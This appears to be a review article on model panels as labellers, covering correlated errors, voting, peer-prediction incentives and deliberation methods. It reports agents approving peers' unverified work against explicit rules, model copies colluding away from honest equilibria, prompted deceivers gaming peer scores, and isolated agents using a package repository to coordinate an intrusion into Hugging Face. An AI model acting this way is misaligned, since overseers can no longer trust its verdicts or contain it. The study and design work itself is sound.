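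Faulty answer keys could account for much of the correlation among strong judges. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and two judges otherwise err independently on 4% of items. Both will usually be marked wrong on the mislabeled items, which alone produces an error correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random faults to the key barely changed the correlation among their small models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect. The effect is much larger for judges that are right 92% of the time. The audit of physics benchmarks by Ansari and colleagues suggests that this is a real possibility.

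### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Majority voting also works less well when the models differ in quality. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

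At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the group knows the answers but that no unsupervised rule can extract them. The figure can't support this because each question has four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15).

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 75%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the vote, but someone without an answer key would not have known to trust that model.

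Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far adding models can take such a panel. In their model, each labeller has a hidden score on every question, part of it common to all labellers, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If every labeller errs with probability ε and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of the best possible rule approaches

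Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 23%. An unlimited number of models that are each right 70% of the time would then be right at most 77% of the time, even with the best way of combining their votes. The correlation ρ belongs to the hidden scores and is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that with independent errors the best panel consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions can be worth more.

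### A jury that beats trained verifiers

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of agreement. The jury consists of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves the problem alone, without seeing any proposed answers. Qwen3-235B separately generates 12 candidate answers, and the jury picks one by vote.

Liu compared the jury with four verifiers, models that other teams had trained to score solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems where each method chose a correct answer. MATH-500 and the two AIME sets contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science. "Best verifier" is the highest score among the four on each set, and "perfect choice" is the score from picking a correct candidate whenever there is one.

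| Method | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the 12 candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best verifier | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Jury | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The jury matched or beat every verifier on every set, with no training or labels. Its margins over the best verifier are small, and none is statistically significant. Liu reports significant gains over three of the verifiers on MATH-500 and on GPQA. The verifiers were open models built for mathematics, so a newer general model used as a judge might outperform them.

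The gain comes from using different models. Liu compared panels of different models with panels that sampled one model repeatedly, keeping size and average accuracy the same. On AIME 2024, the panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points, so most of the evidence comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

The GPQA scores may be unreliable. The jury's majority answer was right only 36.9% of the time, which is low for models of this class on four-option questions. Some of the answers Liu quotes are written out in words and numbers, and two of the six unanimous jury answers marked wrong were right but in a different format. The grading may have missed other right answers too.

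### Why wrong answers need room to scatter

The jury's success is puzzling at first, because its members' errors are far from independent. The errors had a mean correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated samples from one model. By the effective-number formula, the four jurors are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.47), or about 1.7, independent labellers, a lower effective number than that of Kohli's nine judges.

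Liu's rule for when a jury works explains this with three quantities: the members' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and s, the probability that a model that errs gives the most common wrong answer. The rule assumes that each problem has a difficulty drawn from a beta distribution, and that given the difficulty the models err independently. A jury of M models then all give the same wrong answer with probability

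s^M × Π_j [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1,

where j runs from 0 to M − 1. The product is the probability that all M models err, and s^M is the probability that their errors coincide. For three models with a = 0.7 the rule gives:

| Error correlation ρ | Errors on the common wrong answer, s | Jury's accuracy | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 71.4% | 15.0% |
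| 0.5 | 50% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

The models fail on the same problems equally often in the second and third rows. But when only half of the errors land on the same wrong answer, jurors who are all wrong rarely agree with each other. Part of the jump in accuracy is an artefact of the rule, which counts a tie as a right answer. If the jury broke ties at random, the third row's accuracy would be 74.8%.

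The rule's predictions of the jury's accuracy were off by an average of 2.8 points across seven benchmarks. For these predictions, Liu replaced s with the measured shares of several common wrong answers. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where the rule predicted 53.1% and the jury scored 43.3%. Counting ties as right may explain part of this gap.

This largely reconciles the jury with the sceptics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so s is always 100%. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers. The sceptics' own figures fit this account. In one test, when a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 20% to 63% of the wrong responses on the harder AIME problems, compared with 65% to 87% on the easier MATH set.

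The games that ask players to label a proposed answer "correct" or "incorrect" therefore lose the jury's main advantage, because two discriminators that reject an answer for unrelated reasons look the same as two that share a misconception. Having each model solve the problem itself and comparing the solutions would show which mistake each made, although this requires problems whose answers a program can match. Liu did something similar for code by running programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. When all the programs behaved alike, 95.2% of them passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not.

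### Factual and subjective labels

Some labels have no underlying fact for a jury to converge on. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 model judges, counting variants of the same model separately, on answers written in Indian languages. Three people had rated every answer in one of its two datasets, so the study could compare how closely models agreed with people and how closely people agreed with one another. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters on this dataset, which five models judged.

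| What the raters scored | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the checkable requirements, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On the two requirements that the researchers class as subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. The models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their shared judgments partly differed from people's. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the models' common view but no closer to people's. A peer-prediction game among the models would reward that shared taste.

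Mukherjee and colleagues propose a test that needs only human ratings, so it can be done before running any model. They compute the number of independent directions in which raters disagree, which can't exceed three with three raters, and report that it separates the checkable category from the subjective ones. The evidence comes from three categories, one of which is checkable. The test is also only a screen, because a model's scores can vary in as many directions as people's and still depend on the wrong things.

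### Testing a panel in advance

For labels with a right answer, the most useful measurement is how often the whole panel gives the same wrong label on a sample of items with trusted labels. Dividing this by how often the panel is unanimous gives the error rate of its unanimous labels. Liu's jury of four models was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5% of those. Its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. By Liu's grading, at least, the jury was diverse enough to label competition mathematics but not the other two tests.

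The effective number is a poorer guide. Kohli recommends caution when it is less than half the panel's size. By that standard, Liu's jury, at 1.7 out of 4, would call for the same caution on mathematics as on science.

The sample can be fairly small. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items, and Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough to predict a jury's accuracy. Measuring rare shared errors takes a larger sample. If a panel is never unanimously wrong on 300 items, its true rate of unanimous error could still be as high as 1%. Because answer keys contain faults, someone should also check each unanimous "error" by hand before counting it against the panel.

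The sample also has to resemble the items that need labels. Liu found that how wrong answers cluster carried over from some benchmarks to others, but accuracy and error correlation had to be measured again on the new ones. Hossain and colleagues warn against assuming that their estimates hold for other panels or tasks. Items with trusted labels are usually ones people could check, and models may share more mistakes on items nobody can check.

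## Do models reach the truthful equilibrium and stay there?

Even when a panel's members make different mistakes, the panel gives good labels only if they report what they see. The theorems behind these games show that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but not that a group will settle there rather than at some other equilibrium, that players adjusting their answers step by step will find it, or that several players won't leave it together.

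### How many players it takes to tip a group

Della Penna and Reid describe three equilibria for a group of informed and uninformed labellers. Everyone may label at random, the informed labellers may be honest while the rest guess, or everyone may follow a shared prejudice, such as exam graders favouring neat handwriting. The random equilibrium is fragile because if two labellers switch to the prejudice, all the others do better by following them, and if two informed labellers switch to honesty, the other informed labellers do better by joining them.

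They give no such number for the other two equilibria. They conjecture that, with equal numbers of informed and uninformed players, the group will favour either the prejudice or the informed signal, whichever has lower entropy (is more predictable). If so, the group would favour a prejudice such as "nearly every answer is correct".

Output agreement pays players for matching. The table shows exactly how many players have to switch before each of the others does better by following. It assumes that 20 players label answers, half of which are right, that each is paid for matching a randomly chosen other player, and that their errors are independent.

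| Accuracy of each player | Honest group: players who must start always saying "correct" | Group that always says "correct": players who must become honest |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 17 |
| 80% | 6 | 14 |
| 90% | 8 | 12 |

In the first row, a player facing 3 partners who always say "correct" and 16 honest ones matches 57% of the time by being honest and 58% by always saying "correct". Each player who switches to always saying "correct" gives the next a stronger incentive to do the same. Accurate labellers are harder to move away from honesty because they agree more often when honest, but even at 90% accuracy it takes fewer players to move the group away from honesty than to bring it back.

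The determinant payment in Peer Elicitation Games removes this asymmetry. A player scored against a peer that always says "correct" receives zero whatever the player does, so a single honest peer makes honesty the better choice.

### People paid by peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested which equilibrium people choose. The players were more than 3,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each player imagined being a child who had secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house that gave them out in known proportions. A clown asked what the candy was and paid according to everyone's claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds without talking, but each player saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

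One payment rule paid honest players $0.91 on average, but would have paid them $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone had named the same candy every time. Under rules of this kind, most players coordinated on an uninformative equilibrium. Other rules paid most for agreeing with most, but not all, of the other players. Under one of these, players would earn $0.15 each if they all named the same candy every time and $0.50 each if they were all honest. These rules stopped players from coordinating on one candy but did not make them honest. Most players were consistently truthful when the payment did not use peer prediction.

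The setting may overstate the danger, because the instructions said that any claim was acceptable, the candy meant nothing to the players, and an honest claim took no more effort than a false one. Peer prediction is more useful when examining the item is tiring and people would otherwise skip it. Gao and colleagues also point to an earlier survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used the Bayesian Truth Serum. Another experiment from 2014 found that workers made more effort under simple payment rules and did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. It offered many possible reports, which may have made coordination harder than it would be with only the labels "correct" and "incorrect".

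### Players who learn by adjusting

Learning players need not reason about equilibria. They only have to do more of whatever has paid well. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, study a large population in which each strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is the share of players using a strategy, U its payoff and A the average payoff, then

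rate of change of x = x × (U − A).

This is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, the kind of update that Peer Elicitation Games uses. The quantity of interest is honesty's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the whole population ends up honest.

In one example, each player sees a signal of 0 or 1 that is right 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the true answer. Under output agreement, the population could end with everyone reporting the same signal even when at least half started honest. Solving the equation shows that if the remaining players always report 1, honest reporting prevails only when more than 69% of the population starts honest. The original peer-prediction method did no better, and the rule that punishes complete agreement still led to nearly uniform reporting.

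Payments computed over several tasks did much better. In examples with two signals, the population converged to honesty from every mixed starting point, although one rule needed many players on each task. Shnayder and colleagues modeled student graders using data from large online courses and found honesty most stable under Correlated Agreement, which pays for matches on the same task beyond those expected between different tasks. The convergence proof by Feng and colleagues is for the same rule and also requires learners to exploit their accumulated rewards fully.

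Both results apply only to players that use one strategy for every task. They don't cover a group that says "correct" for biology and "incorrect" for physics, even though a language model can easily tell the two subjects apart. Shnayder and colleagues also left out strategies that swap the labels.

### Language models playing games

The games above assume players that pursue their payoff, but language models do so only roughly. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ. The table shows one version, with the row player's prize first in each cell and the column player's second.

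| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

A player whose choice is predictable loses, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random. Row must play Top half the time, because that makes Column indifferent between its two options. Column must play Left one time in eight, because then Top and Bottom both earn Row $18.75 on average. The $80 prize therefore changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's.

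The models did the opposite, playing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned step by step without a random-number tool. In the original experiment, people played Top 96% of the time. Foster tested all six models in both roles, in this version and in another with a smaller top prize, and play differed significantly from equilibrium in all 24 combinations. In a symmetric version, where the equilibrium is to play each option half the time, the models' average was close to one half only because they nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first and Foster varied the order.

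In a sample of replies, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 computed the equilibrium odds correctly but then argued for a single choice instead of randomizing. Even when Foster gave the models unequal odds and asked only that they follow those odds, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 chose the likelier option in all 3,840 of their reasoned replies. A random-number tool brought all six models within about 3 percentage points of the stated odds. In the game itself, an opponent could still gain 4% to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against four of the six, partly because some models stopped using the tool when their own prize was large.

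The failure to randomise does little direct harm to peer prediction, since honest reporting requires no randomness. It matters more where a player must be unpredictable, for example in choosing which steps of an argument to check, so a program should make that choice. The preference for the first-listed option is more worrying. If a payment leaves a model indifferent, as the determinant payment does when all its peers are uninformative, the order of the options in the prompt may decide the label. Foster's models were among the smaller ones in their families, so stronger models may do better.

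Models are much better than people at choosing the same answer, but worse at choosing different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and a group of people for simple answers, such as the name of a city. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

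Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how models find a common choice, using questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models relied on cues such as an option's position or its central place among the alternatives. They did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but much worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice depended more on culture. Longer reasoning did not help, and with it OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first item of a randomly ordered list.

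In *Trick or Treat*, people needed repeated rounds and a record of past claims to coordinate. Models may not need these, because they share the habits that make one answer stand out. That would make uninformative equilibria easier for them to reach. But their similarity might help a designer who uses the payment rule that punishes complete agreement. That rule still has uninformative equilibria, but they require one player to report differently from the other three. Copies of a model may struggle to do this because nothing decides which of them should differ, though nobody seems to have tested it.

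### Whether training can replace strategic reasoning

A theorem about equilibrium doesn't apply to labels from players that are not at equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues write that a model can get there if developers train it on the peer-prediction score, or if it reasons about how to get the highest score when it answers. Foster's results weaken the case for relying on reasoning, since models that had worked out the equilibrium still didn't play it.

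Training is a better answer to the objection, because it can work even if the model does not understand the game. The results on learning players suggest that training should make a nearly honest model more honest under a payment whose truthful equilibrium has a large basin of attraction. They also suggest that under output agreement, training can move the model towards always saying "correct".

The evidence from real training is thinner. Qiu and colleagues trained a deceptive model to be honest again, and its score also rose under an expert that hadn't supplied the training signal. But they fixed the training pairs in advance, so the experiment can't show whether the honesty would have lasted. Mytsyk and colleagues used a reward that did respond to the model's changing answers, and it drove Phi-3 to give constant answers.

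When all the players are copies of one model, a training step also changes all of them at once. An honest group then doesn't have to resist a stubborn minority, but if the group drifts from honesty, no honest players remain to correct it. The convergence proof for Peer Elicitation Games holds only near honesty, and it doesn't establish how often training starts close enough for the proof to apply.

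### Leaving honesty together

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several may still gain by changing together. Copies of a model can do this without communicating. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 one-shot games among copies of 13 models and told each player that its counterparts ran the same model. They scored the joint payoff on a scale where −1 is the worst outcome, 0 is the equilibrium with the lowest joint payoff, and 1 is the best outcome.

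In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 on this game. Their copies cooperated often enough to earn more than they would at equilibrium, although the prompt told each to maximise its own reward. In a labelling game that gives the highest reward when everyone says "correct", the same tendency to cooperate would make the labels unreliable.

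This did not carry over to larger groups. In team games with four to six players in all, most open models fell below the equilibrium payoff once each player had three options. They also did badly in two-player games that rewarded players for making different choices, where several scored below −0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so the results provide little evidence about how a group of leading models would behave.

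Some payment rules resist such joint moves better than others. The proof by Mytsyk and colleagues covers large groups that agree on an answering rule. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover only one deceiver at a time, so they also tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with one, two or three instructed to deceive.

When the expert was Mistral-7B, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once deceivers made up at least half the group. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest answers mostly scored higher even then, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceivers. Equilibrium depends on how one participant's score changes between an honest and a deceptive answer while the other three answers stay fixed. In that comparison, with the small expert, honesty scored higher on average for every mix of participants, so even a participant whose three peers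 were all deceptive would gain on average by answering honestly.

The deceivers in this test were prompted to deceive and had not learned to exploit the score. Players that trained together might find a lie that suits the expert. These games don't yet have guarantees like those in distributed computing, where a system keeps working as long as only a limited share of its parts misbehave, but Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for them.

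A designer can also try to isolate the players, but that has failed in practice. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents that were meant to be isolated in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation used a package repository as a shared message board and coordinated an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Why approving unchecked work pays

Luo and colleagues study a simpler way for players to stop checking. In each of ten episodes, two agents both solve a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rules require them to reject.

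Each agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the other's work was in fact correct. Let p be the probability that the work is correct. An agent without the log then expects

- 10 × p for accepting
- 10 × (1 − p) for rejecting.

Accepting scores higher whenever p is above ½. Here the agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so blind acceptance scored 8.7 points and following the rule scored 1.3.

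Agents learned this from accurate feedback. An agent would reject correct work, learn of the mistake, and write itself a note that the rule was too strict. In an earlier study with ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of the ten-episode runs. The agents drifted towards approving everything even though the payoff here depends on the truth rather than on peers' reports. Their verdicts were mostly right but no longer gave any information about which work was wrong.

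The obvious fix is a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and +1. Accepting then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting earns 1 − 2p, so rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| Probability that the peer is right | Penalty λ needed to deter blind acceptance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
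| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow as the agents improve, so to set it, a designer must know how often they are right, which is what the labels were supposed to show.

Luo and colleagues instead make the reward depend on whether an agent has received the full log. With the log, an agent earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without it, the agent earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, regardless of the work's quality. Rejecting is therefore the better choice without the log for every p, and an agent still has a reason to obtain the log when it can. They used this reward to train Qwen3.6-27B on runs of six episodes. On new ten-episode runs, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. When the message limit allowed agents to send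 the log, acceptances backed by a log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so the model had not learned to reject everything.

The remedy still used an answer key during training, both to score verdicts on logs that arrived and to reward agents for solving their own tasks. The penalty for accepting without a log needs no key, because a program checks whether the log's text appears in the messages. This check shows that the evidence arrived, but not whether the agent understood it. Labelling games could use a similar rule, giving no reward for a "correct" verdict that comes without a calculation, a test result or a source that a program can confirm.

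### How a wrong answer locks in

Players that read one another's answers can also be misled when there is no payoff. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had four small open models answer questions, then answer again after seeing the views of six named people. On TruthfulQA, the average probability that an answer supported a particular false claim was 14.2% without peers. It fell to 9.0% when all six were right and rose by much more, to 32.6%, when all six repeated the false claim.

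Guerra and colleagues also found that seeing the six people's views changed how five of six model judges rated the same answer. With the views visible, Mistral-7B tended to rate answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. A game that depends on private signals should therefore collect every report before any player or judge sees another's.

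Some systems let agents keep a shared record and update it from one another's entries. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, works out how an error becomes permanent there. The record has 16 slots, each holding one of two answers. At every update an agent reads three slots at random and writes the majority answer into a random slot. If a share x of the slots is wrong, the new entry is wrong with probability

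3x² − 2x³.

When half the slots are wrong (x = 0.5), the next entry is wrong with probability 0.5. When x is above 0.5, that probability is greater than x, so the error spreads. For example, with 14 of 16 slots wrong, x is 0.875 and the next entry is wrong with probability 0.96.

An outside check replaces a random slot with the true answer. Nine checks in a row reduce the expected number of wrong slots from 14 to 7.8, just below half the record. But the group is small enough that chance matters. Some checks hit slots that are already right, and later updates can move the record back toward the wrong answer. After nine checks, the record still ends up entirely wrong 47.6% of the time, and it takes 23 checks to bring that below 5%.

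Occasional checks spread over time can fail to correct a wrong majority. If a share u of updates are checks, a wrong majority can hold where the share x of wrong slots satisfies (1 − u)(3x² − 2x³) = x, or equivalently (1 − u)(3x − 2x²) = 1. Since 3x − 2x² is at most 9/8, the equation has no solution once u exceeds 1/9. With 5% checks, about 94% of the slots in a large record can stay wrong for a long time. A system that can write the true answer to every slot needs only one check, so Gupta's figures apply to systems that must correct entries one at a time.

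Real models only partly follow this rule. When Gupta gave two models three reports each, GPT-4.1 mini followed the majority almost every time, while GPT-4.1 nano did so less reliably. Across 108 simulated records, the experiment did not show whether early, late or evenly spread checks worked best.

### What a few verified items buy

A check that only corrects one entry doesn't change the players' incentives. Della Penna and Reid instead use verified items to identify honest players. The organiser can then judge other players by how well they agree with an honest player on shared items, and use those players to judge the rest. A known prejudice works almost as well, because the organiser can see who follows it.

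The verified items should include answers known to be wrong. If 90% of answers are right, a player that always says "correct" will label 20 randomly chosen verified items without a mistake 12% of the time. But if given three known-wrong answers, it will mislabel all of them, which an honest labeller with 80% accuracy would do less than 1% of the time.

Items with known answers can also show that a judge has little signal to report. Guerra and colleagues had their four open-model judges rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, answers known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. No reward rule can make up for the separation the judges lack without the correct answer.

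A small amount of verified data changes what players want to report only if it carries a lot of weight. Suppose 5% of the items are secretly verified, labellers judge 70% of answers correctly, and half of the answers are correct. Players score a point for matching the verified label on those items and for agreeing with other players on the rest. If everyone else always says "correct", a player that sees "incorrect" gains 0.4 points on average by reporting it on a verified item, but loses a full point on every other item. Honest reporting is better for the player only if a verified item counts for more than 47 times as much as an ordinary one. Della Penna and Reid's "small amount" of verified data is enough because players in their model care only about whether the organiser identifies them as informed.

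Under the determinant payment, a player whose peers always say "correct" earns nothing from them whatever it reports, so any reward on verified items makes honesty the better choice. Such a reward also breaks the tie between reporting every label honestly and reversing every label. The reward must be larger when players share a rule of labelling by subject. If a player's one peer follows that rule, the player earns 16 points on a batch of eight questions by following it too, and nothing on average by being honest. With one verified item per batch, honest labellers are right on it 70% of the time and followers of the rule 50%, so a correct label on it would have to be worth more than 80 points to make honesty the better choice.

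## Accuracy and cost against a vote or one good labeller

A game may not be worth running even if its players are honest and have different weaknesses. The players must judge each item before they can be rewarded for it, and a majority vote can then be taken on their judgments at no extra cost. The game therefore has to improve on both that vote and the labels that one better labeller would produce for the same money.

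### The truth serum against a plain vote

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* makes the most direct comparison. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and the paper compared a majority vote with several versions of the serum and with the surprisingly popular rule. Every version was about one point less accurate than the vote. A smaller test on 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge showed the same pattern.

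The serum and its relatives almost certainly differed from the vote in correctness on only six to nine of the 871 items, and the vote was right every time. This can be worked out from the reported p-values. The McNemar test used here looks only at items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two methods were equally good, each such item would be equally likely to favour either one. Six items all favouring the same method would give p = 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031, eight would give 0.0078 and nine would give 0.0039, which are exactly the reported values.

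For example, suppose three of four models approve a change, one rejects it, and all four predict that 85% will approve. Approval is then less common than predicted and scores ln(0.75 / 0.85) = −0.13, while rejection scores ln(0.25 / 0.15) = 0.51, so the rule selects rejection. Models trained on much the same data rarely include an informed minority, so the dissenter is more likely to be mistaken than better informed. The paper also notes that a model's stated forecast is itself sampled text and need not match any consistent set of beliefs.

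The experiment tests the serum as a way of combining answers, without training the models on the payment, so it gives little evidence about the training results of Mytsyk and colleagues. It also doesn't show that a team beats one good labeller. The author withdrew that claim because the panel's results on the hardest items were saturated, which made the test uninformative.

### How calibration can improve while accuracy falls

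The serum did better on calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. A labeller is well calibrated if the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts labels into groups by confidence and computes

Σ (share of items in the group) × |share right − average confidence|.

Every version of the serum had a calibration error 21% to 32% lower than the vote's. Calibration error can fall even when accuracy does too. In a hypothetical panel of four, for example, the vote's confidence is the share of voters who chose the winning label. The payment rule assigns slightly lower confidence to every item and overturns one correct majority in every hundred items.

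| Items | Share of items | Vote: confidence | Vote: right | Payment rule: confidence | Payment rule: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 80% | 1.00 | 90% | 0.96 | 90% |
| Three against one | 20% | 0.75 | 65% | 0.72 | 60% |

The vote is right on 85% of items and has a calibration error of 0.10. The payment rule is right on 84%, but its calibration error is 0.072, or 28% lower. The vote is badly overconfident when everyone agrees, which happens on most items, so even a small cut in confidence there outweighs the extra mistakes. The paper similarly attributes both the lower accuracy and the reduced overconfidence to shrinkage.

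Better calibration helps a user decide how far to trust a label. But lowering every confidence by a similar amount leaves the items in the same order, so it doesn't help the user choose which labels to send to a person. A few hundred trusted labels could also correct the vote's overconfidence, though the serum has the advantage of not needing any.

### Deliberation against one good judge

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three deliberation methods with a simpler baseline. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the baseline, the stronger GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In blind ranking, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts without knowing who wrote them. In rubric scoring, an agent scored the drafts on several criteria. In the debate, each draft had one agent defending it, and GPT-4o chose the winner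 after hearing the arguments. GPT-4o then compared the outputs.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks a draft | 82.5 | 6,400 |
| Blind ranking | 3.2 | 6,323 |
| Rubric scoring | 0.6 | 8,346 |
| Debate | 13.8 | 15,884 |

Models read and write text as word fragments called tokens, and providers usually charge for them. Kaushal and Singh say deliberation costs 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the baseline, but in their own figures blind ranking costs slightly less than the baseline, rubric scoring 1.3 times as much and the debate 2.5 times as much.

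The 82.5% is probably inflated, because GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answer and judged the comparisons, and a grader tends to prefer a draft it has already chosen. Kaushal and Singh had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge the outputs again. It agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of all verdicts and on 78.1% of those that favoured the baseline. If both figures describe the same comparisons, Claude agreed with only about 23% of the verdicts against the baseline, so it preferred the baseline about as often whichever answer GPT-4o had preferred. This supports the overall preference for the baseline but not the verdicts on individual questions.

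The result does suggest that one capable judge reading several drafts is a strong alternative to a panel. Other evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which, compared with other decision methods, voting improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus improved it by only 2.8% on knowledge tasks. That fits the results for Liu's jury, which gained most where wrong answers could differ widely from one another.

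### ECON: a game that replaces messages with beliefs

Models that read one another's answers use many tokens. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ECON, a system meant to use fewer. A coordinator model writes a strategy of about 50 tokens for the question, three other models answer without seeing one another's work, and the coordinator merges their answers into one.

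In the game, each of the three language models is attached to a small neural network that represents what Xie and colleagues call the model's beliefs about the others. The network uses these beliefs to set the model's sampling temperature and repetition penalty. Training adjusts only the small networks, which have about two million parameters in total. The aim is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player has private information and does as well as it can on average, given its beliefs about what the others know and will do.

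As Xie and colleagues describe it, the payoff needs no answer key. It is a weighted sum of three scores, with starting weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in most of their experiments:

0.4 × (similarity to the coordinator's final answer) + 0.4 × (coordinator's score for the answer) + 0.2 × (coordinator's score for its contribution).

All three scores depend on the coordinator, so a player gets a higher payoff by agreeing with it even when it is wrong. If the coordinator settles on a false answer, a player that shares it might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for a payoff of 0.78, while one with the right answer might score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, for a payoff of 0.34. The equilibrium is in effect output agreement with a leader. Xie and colleagues also used different training settings for different models and benchmarks, and choosing them well normally requires some labelled data.

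The table gives ECON's accuracy with LLaMA 3.1 70B in every role, with tokens per question in brackets. GSM-Hard is a harder version of GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Vote among 64 answers | Three-round discussion | ECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.4% (11,917) | 71.6% (2,155) | 81.5% (1,630) |
| GSM8K | 89.6% (9,574) | 86.3% (1,392) | 92.7% (1,132) |
| GSM-Hard | 39.8% (16,725) | 42.0% (3,031) | 51.4% (1,519) |

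Across three models and these benchmarks, ECON used 21.4% fewer tokens than the discussion. Letting the players see everything the others wrote raised accuracy by only 1.1% but increased token use by 42.4%.

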